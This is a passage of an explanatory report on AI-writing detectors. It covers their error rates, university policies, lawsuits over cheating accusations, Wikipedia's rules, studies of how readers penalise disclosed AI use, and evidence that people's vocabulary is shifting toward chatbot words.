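We can't work out from the 750 alone what share of the flags would be wrong. If a tenth of the 75,000 papers had been machine-written, a detector that caught 90% of them would have made 6,750 correct flags and 675 false ones. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what happens to a flagged student.

Other universities followed. Montclair State University stopped using the detector in November 2023, according to its *Automatic Detection of AI Writing*, which lists Michigan State, Northwestern and the University of Texas at Austin among those that had already made similar decisions. The University of Waterloo stopped in 2025, according to the *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that offers students essay reviews and AI checks.

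Some universities have kept the detector but limited its role. University of Georgia's *Academic Honesty and Generative AI* still explains how to read Turnitin's scores. The University of Southern Mississippi tells teachers that a result is not a finding of authorship and "not evidence that can stand alone" in a misconduct case. Michigan State's guidance is nearly the same, so universities disagree more about whether to produce a score than about what it proves.

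Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, want detectors out of education altogether. A plagiarism checker finds a matching source that the student and teacher can both inspect, whereas a detector produces only an estimate that nobody can verify. Bassett and colleagues point out that a false positive looks exactly like a correct flag. This is a good argument against punishing anyone on a score alone, but a less persuasive one against using a score to decide whom to talk to, as long as the conversation gives an innocent student a real chance to be cleared.

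### Accusations that reached court

GradPilot had found six American lawsuits over alleged AI cheating by June 2026.

| Case | Basis of the accusation | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newby v. Adelphi University | Turnitin and professor's judgement | Student won in January 2026 |
| Yang v. University of Minnesota | GPTZero and faculty judgement | State appeal court upheld expulsion in February 2026 |
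| Harris v. Hingham (high school) | Teacher's judgement | Judge refused to raise the grade in November 2024; final outcome unconfirmed |
| Rignol v. Yale | Teaching staff's suspicions and GPTZero | Pending |
| Doe v. University of Michigan | Instructor's judgement | Pending |
| Kato v. Palo Alto school district | Turnitin | Pending |

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 that Turnitin scored as 100% AI. According to Newsday, the professor did not regard the score as conclusive, but also found the essay too advanced for a first-year student and lacking in required details. Newby denied using AI, and two other detectors his parents tried both gave a 0% chance of AI. The university upheld the accusation, and Newby got a zero and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to suspension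 or expulsion, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026).

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding. The professor had later encouraged Newby to contest the finding, which undermined the original accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. The ruling doesn't address whether Turnitin's detector is accurate.

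The two contrary results were worth considering, but they didn't cancel out Turnitin's. If a detector misses half of all machine text, its "human" verdict only about halves the odds that a machine wrote the essay. Adelphi had a better source of evidence in a tutor from its own support programme, who had helped Newby with the essay and could have described how he wrote it.

The Yale case is still undecided. Thierry Rignol, a French student on an executive MBA course, sued in February 2025 over a final exam he took the previous spring. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026), a teaching assistant picked his exam out of 72, partly because of its length. A professor then reported that GPTZero rated several answers as likely machine-written, that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's, and that Rignol did relatively badly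 on the question where AI helped least. Rignol denies using AI and argues that GPTZero is biased against non-native writers.

These clues may not be independent, because long, polished answers could both make a teaching assistant suspicious and trigger a detector. Two competent answers to the same question will also overlap somewhat, so one would have to compare ChatGPT's answer with the other students' exams to tell whether Rignol's overlapped with it unusually.

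Much of the dispute concerns the original file. Yale repeatedly asked for a Microsoft Word document, and it emerged only at the hearing that Rignol had used Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file an hour later. Yale suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", and later gave him an F for breaking the exam rules. In May 2025, a judge refused to lift the suspension because doing so would neither exonerate him nor undo the harm to his reputation, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025). In August 2026, the case was still far from trial.

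GradPilot concludes that students win when a school has mishandled the process, and that no court has yet ruled a detector invalid. The Minnesota ruling fits this view, but only one student has won so far, which is too few to establish a pattern.

### Editors and publishers

Freelance writers have even less protection than students, because a client can turn down their work without giving a reason. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the ghostwriter Sally McGraw sent a prospective client a writing sample, and the client replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word and believes she lost the job because of the flags. The client told NPR that she had chosen someone else for experience and fit.

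Editors turn to detectors because they have too much to read. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it had to close temporarily to new work. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that suspect submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects writers' reputations, but a writer who was wrongly flagged never learns that there was a flag to contest.

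Public accusations are harder to undo. The Atlantic reports that nearly every recent high-profile case began with Pangram, including that of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, which was withdrawn shortly before its American release. Hachette had already published it in Britain. Westenberg's *The AI writing witchhunt is idiotic* reports that Ballard denies using AI herself and has mentioned an acquaintance she hired. No detector could determine who used the model, because a flag concerns only the text.

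In another case, Pangram flagged a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as fully machine-written. *Stylometric Summer?* (anotherpanacea, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged all twelve of the story's 400-word sections with high confidence. Twelve flagged sections are stronger evidence than one, but far weaker than flags on twelve stories by different people, because the sections all share one style.

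Public accusations of machine writing are less reliable than detectors' error rates suggest, because people are more likely to post a flag than a pass. If readers run 10,000 human-written articles through a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they should expect one false flag. If they post a screenshot of it, other people won't see the 9,999 articles that passed.

### Wikipedia's rules

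In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets them nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which avoids a discussion that can take a week. Typical evidence includes sentences meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and references that are invented or unrelated to the subject.

People almost never write a chatbot's greeting into an article themselves, so the false-positive rate for this sign is close to zero and a match is convincing even if machine-written articles are rare. But it misses everyone who deletes the greeting. An invented reference is weaker evidence of machine authorship, but it is a good reason to remove the material whoever wrote it.

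In March 2026, the editors went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for copyediting one's own writing and translating from another language's Wikipedia. These exceptions make the ban harder to enforce, because a translated article can read like a generated one. Since September 2026, the site has also warned people who paste in text that carries hidden data from a chatbot, and a mistaken warning delays an honest contributor by a few seconds.

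### Evidence other than a score

A document's history can show how someone wrote it. GradPilot reports that a student at the University of California, Davis, whom GPTZero flagged in 2023, cleared his name with his Google Docs edit history. This evidence adds more than a second detector does because it doesn't depend on prose style. But a cheat can retype a chatbot's answer, and an honest student may have worked on paper or kept only the final file. Teachers who want drafts as evidence should state in the assignment which files to keep.

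A teacher can also ask the student to explain the essay in person. Suppose 80% of students who submitted machine-written essays would fail this oral examination, as would 10% of honest students. If a flagged essay has a 48% chance of being machine-written, a fail raises that chance to 88% and a pass lowers it to 17%. The examination adds this much information because its errors have little to do with the detector's.

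Those percentages are invented, and the errors could be larger. An oral examination tests understanding, so a cheat who has studied the essay may pass, and a nervous student who wrote the essay may fail. At 20 minutes each, oral examinations for the 7,425 flagged papers in the Vanderbilt example would take 2,475 hours.

Disclosure is useful where the rules permit AI, but people who break a ban on AI have no reason to disclose their use. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) describes an assignment in which students hand in their own draft and an AI-corrected version, with comments on the AI's mistakes. The teacher can then see what the model contributed without estimating it from the prose.

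Marina and colleagues also collect ways to redesign assignments, such as asking for weekly drafts or having students write short paragraphs in class as samples of their natural style. These suggestions come from teachers' experience, not from trials measuring how much cheating they prevent. Setting topics too recent for a model's training data is less useful now that chatbots can search the web. Supervised writing is much harder to cheat in, but it leaves no time for the research and revision that a long essay is meant to teach.

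### Whether to use detectors at all

Accusations would continue without detectors. The Hingham and Michigan cases both began with a teacher's own judgement. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, people who didn't use language models for writing flagged about half of the human-written articles as machine-written. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts is far less likely than such a reader to cause a false accusation.

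Undetected machine text also harms honest writers. A generated essay can take a scholarship from someone who did the work, and *Clarkesworld* shut out human authors too when it closed submissions. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that the magazine later reopened, claiming it could separate human and machine stories well enough.

In *AI Detection Doesn't Work*, Sparks quotes a defender of Turnitin's detector who compares it to cancer screening, which doctors use despite its false positives. Doctors follow a positive scan with a biopsy before they operate, so the comparison supports detectors only if a school also investigates a flag before it punishes anyone, for example by checking drafts or questioning the student.

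Detectors are also least likely to catch people who set out to deceive them. When The Atlantic's reporter put chatbot articles through a humanizer called Walter Writes AI, Pangram rated every result as human-written. Some detectors hardly work at all. GradPilot cites a US Federal Trade Commission case against Workado, which advertised its detector as 98% accurate when it was right about 53% of the time.

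How much evidence an institution needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. An editor who uses flags only to decide what to read first can tolerate many false ones. Someone who considers one wrongful expulsion as bad as 99 undetected cheats should expel a student only when the probability of cheating is above 99%. After a single flag from the detector with a 1% false-positive rate, the probability is just below 99% even if half of all essays are machine-written, and far below it if only one in a hundred is.

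## How suspicion affects readers' trust and the way people write

Most suspicions never lead to a misconduct hearing or a court case. A reader who thinks a chatbot wrote something may enjoy it less or trust its author less, and the author may never learn why. Writers who expect this have a reason to hide their use of AI or to avoid words that sound like a chatbot's.

### What a label costs

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people to test how readers judge creative writing they believe a machine wrote. ChatGPT wrote the samples, and the researchers changed only what they told readers about the author. In one experiment, which used poems about impermanence, regret and memory, some participants read that ChatGPT had written the poem and others that "a poet" had (*Online Appendix*).

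Participants rated the same writing an average of 6.2% lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. They enjoyed it less and found it less authentic, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the loss of authenticity explains the lower ratings. Describing the AI in more human terms or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the drop. The last experiment ended in June 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

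The penalty may be larger when people judge the writer instead of the text. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure specified that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the result.

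Schilke and Reimann think people see AI use as less legitimate than working unaided. According to *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, a summary from the journal that published their study, the penalty for disclosing AI use appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory (OBHDP, 2025). Requiring everyone to disclose would therefore not remove it.

### The incentive to stay silent

Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when someone else exposes a person's AI use than when the person discloses it. Whether disclosure is better for the writer depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that disclosure lowers a reader's trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30% (the second figure is invented). Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. Since readers seldom suspect AI unless something prompts them to, most writers of everyday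 messages can expect their AI use to go unnoticed.

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one person worried that others would think "I didn't do any work", and another would "probably be ashamed" to admit using the tools. Some were willing to disclose their use of AI if they could explain how little it had done. A bare label leaves out that explanation, so readers may judge someone who asked for help with one paragraph as harshly as someone who generated the whole text.

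Researchers face the same problem when journals ask them to declare AI use. Several participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) preferred vague statements because they worried about readers' reactions. Editors and reviewers said they largely had to rely on authors to report AI use honestly. The penalty for using AI therefore falls mainly on authors who disclose it.

### Studies that find little or no penalty

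Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author of short fiction. They had Claude write two stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one of them, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author. On a seven-point scale, the 254 participants in the analysis gave average ratings of 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author.

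This result is consistent with the Michigan work. The AI label lowered the rating by 0.20 points, or about 4%, compared with the human label, with a margin of error of about 0.44 points either way. A 6.2% drop would be 0.29 points, well within that range. However, the stories with no author line got the lowest ratings, so the data are also consistent with no penalty. The label did change how much work readers thought the story had taken, with typical estimates of 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude.

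Readers who say they dislike AI writing may not act on it. In an experiment by Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, 654 people read part of a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

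Disclosure can also help where readers already suspect AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written them when there was no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Abstracts written by a person and edited by a model seemed clearest to readers, who gave fully machine-written ones the lowest scores for quality and trust. Disclosure therefore doesn't always lower trust, and its effect may depend on whether readers think AI is appropriate for the task.

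### Admissions essays

Unlike participants in a laboratory study, an admissions officer who suspects AI use can deny an applicant a place. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, by Calvin Isley, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each application included at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

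The researchers counted an applicant as an AI user if GPTZero labelled at least one of their essays "AI written" with high confidence. To check for false positives, they used essays from 2020 to 2022. These were almost certainly written without AI, since the 2022 deadline fell the day after ChatGPT's release. They repeated the check with Pangram. The table gives the percentage of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

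| Year | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | Pangram, "AI" | Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 2022 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 11.9 |
| 2023 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 47.1 |
| 2024 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 64.7 |
| 2025 | 56.1 | 45.9 | 63.0 |

The first three rows show how often each rule would wrongly flag an applicant. The two stricter rules did so at most about 1% of the time, so false positives can hardly explain a rise to 56% or 46%, unless people's own writing has become much more like a chatbot's since 2022. The true share of applicants who broke the ban is probably higher, because the researchers did not count partial AI use.

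In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Detectors from 2023 often wrongly flagged second-language writers, but Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants in the older essays. A larger share of international applicants therefore probably did use AI.

Applicants' essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity, and the gains were larger for international applicants. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, an applicant's chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay. AI users also differed from other applicants in many ways. Adjusting for nearly 400 characteristics, including test scores, university grades, work experience and letters of recommendation, reduced the gap to 1.5 points per essay. The average AI user submitted 2.32 such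 essays, for a total penalty of about 3.5 points.

About four-fifths of the original gap disappeared once the researchers compared similar applicants. The rest could still have another cause, since people who generate their essays may put less care into their applications in ways that 400 measurements don't capture. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, as expected if better prose was hiding part of it. But AI use affects quality, so this adjustment can distort the estimate. The results were similar with Pangram instead of GPTZero, so an error specific to one detector is unlikely to explain them.

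The admissions office did not use detectors, so any penalty for AI use had to come from readers' own judgement. To see whether this was plausible, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers' ratings had an AUROC of 0.70, better than chance but far worse than a good detector. GPTZero had also flagged 67.8% of the essays they thought more likely to be AI-written.

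The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being written with AI. After adjustments for the applicant and for a language model's assessment of the essay, each step towards "very likely AI" on a six-point scale of suspicion went with a quality rating 0.11 points lower. The difference between the two ends of the scale would be about half a point out of six. Once suspicion was accounted for, GPTZero's classification made no clear difference to the rating. If suspicion does lower marks, an honest applicant whose writing sounds like a chatbot's would lose as much as someone who used one.

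The officers' opinions of an essay's quality may instead have influenced whether they suspected a machine wrote it, because each officer judged authorship and quality after the same reading. For example, an officer may have suspected a machine because they found the essay dull.

### Accusations in book reviews

In Dibia's collection of critical Amazon reviews, reviewers who suspected AI authorship complained more about shallow content and poor presentation than the other reviewers did. It is again unclear whether the suspicion or the complaints came first.

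The high rate of suspicion for books on generative AI, 35.1%, is based on only 13 of 37 reviews, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 51%. Dibia suggests that a book about AI makes readers think of AI authorship. But that category also had the largest share of self-published books and may contain more machine-written ones. The data can't separate these explanations.

Gardening had the second-highest rate, although its subject was unlikely to suggest AI to readers. Reviewers of gardening books cited evidence such as AI-generated pictures. Of the reviews whose reasons Dibia classified, four of nine in the three non-technical categories cited evidence about how the book was produced, compared with three of 20 in the categories about AI.

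Half of one book's critical reviews in the sample alleged AI authorship, the highest share for any book, but its overall rating was still 4.1 stars out of five. Dibia collected the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful, which potential buyers are likely to see, but did not measure whether the accusations reduced sales.

### Writing under the threat of detection

If suspicion harms writers, they may change how they work when they expect someone to check their text. Daniel Tabach tested this in *Can Humans Detect AI?* with 21 people, who used a Claude chatbot to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. The notice mentioned no penalty and gave no advice on avoiding detection.

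The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. Most people in both groups still handed in text that closely matched one of the chatbot's answers. Tabach scored this overlap from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.953 in the warned group and 0.978 in the other. The groups were also similar in vocabulary, sentence length and use of contractions.

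The 251 judges nevertheless chose the warned writer's piece as the human one in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. They did not know that both writers had access to a chatbot. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something his measurements missed, but one participant accounts for much of the result. This person was in the warned group, never sent the chatbot a message, and wrote two pieces that judges chose 72% and 76% of the time. Without this participant, the figure falls to 52.1%.

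A result of 52.1% is too close to 50% to be convincing. If every piece appeared about equally often, some 1,825 comparisons would remain, and the result would be only about 1.8 standard errors above chance. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats repeated judgements of the same few texts as independent. We can't tell from an experiment with 21 writers whether the warning persuaded one person to write without AI or whether that person intended to do so anyway.

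### Avoiding suspect words

No study appears to have tracked whether individual writers have given up em dashes, and Czuma's counts can't show this either. One reader commented under Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*, "I like the word 'delve' but dare not use it these days!" Speech provides better evidence of this kind of avoidance, because a chatbot can't supply the words directly.

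Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as unscripted. They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the histories of other words that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release, then fell to 15% below it. In a sample covering all subjects, it ended 35% below the estimate (margin of error 7% to 57% below).

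Speakers' use of "delve" began to decline around the time when OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, free to use and the word was becoming notorious. If speakers had only stopped seeing the word in ChatGPT's answers, their use of it should have returned to the expected level. It fell below that level, which suggests that some people were avoiding it. Less famous chatbot words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected levels.

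People seem to avoid only the words they recognise as suspicious. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited machine-written text to match their personal style but seldom removed words associated with AI. They may not have known about the association, or the words may have seemed natural to them.

### Whether human and machine language are converging

Published writing becomes more uniform if many people let the same few models edit it, even if their own writing habits stay the same. This is easy to confuse with a change in people's own language, which happens only if they adopt the models' style when writing or speaking unaided.

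*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, is the largest study of the first kind, with more than 880,000 texts. The researchers scored the complexity of the writing in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and tracked how much the scores varied each month. The variation fell in all three after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but then fell faster.

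They also used Binoculars to estimate how many of the texts were machine-written. Increases in machine text predicted later falls in variation for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. Something else could have caused both trends, so the researchers had three models rewrite 2,000 older stories and abstracts. Rewriting usually reduced variation by a fifth to a half, although variation rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The rewrites also made authors harder to tell apart, as programs that guess traits such as age and personality from writing became about six percentage points less accurate.

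Word counts in research papers have the same limitation, because readers can't tell from them who chose the words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language processing from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that 13% of the words used in both periods had changed significantly in frequency. Some changes reflected new research topics, such as the rise of "prompt", but others resembled the changes GPT-3.5 made when asked to improve older passages. The papers' writers may have adopted the model's vocabulary or pasted in its edits.

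TechRadar's *'The disguise becomes part of the answer key'* describes Fırat Mıhcı's study of 18,989 abstracts. He found that after late 2022, AI-associated words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. In mathematics they rose only from 0.9 to 1.3, which could be chance. Mıhcı founded a company that sells a humanizer, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that human and machine writing are hard to separate.

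The podcasts are better evidence that people's own language is changing. Yakura and colleagues found that 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly compared with people became more common in unscripted science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release. These 28 words typically peaked at about 50% above the expected level. Some podcasters may have read out notes written by a chatbot, despite the filter.

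An experiment by the same team avoids that problem. In it, 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. People also pick up words from each other, so the effect may not be special to chatbots, though far more people talk to a popular chatbot than to any one person. A few minutes is also too short to show a lasting change.

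### Consequences for readers and detectors

If this continued, chatbot words would become weaker clues for readers, and developers would have trouble choosing human examples to train detectors on. Examples from before ChatGPT don't reflect later changes in how people write, but a newer collection will include some machine-written texts labelled as human.

Even a small share of mislabelled examples can make a detector much less accurate when developers use them to set its threshold. Suppose they collect 10,000 recent texts that they believe people wrote, but a model wrote 1,000 of them. If they set the threshold to flag 1% of the collection, the detector flags at most 100 texts, so it misses at least 900 of the machine-written ones. The developers would record a false-positive rate of 1% for a detector that misses at least 90% of such texts.

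So far, there is evidence that people have picked up individual words from chatbots, but not that they have adopted chatbots' sentence patterns, which detectors can also use. The change in speech was also uneven. "Delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts during the months when it was most popular in science ones. Models keep changing too, and Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than its predecessors. Someone who picked up the word from ChatGPT in 2023 may therefore have become less like the chatbots of 2026.
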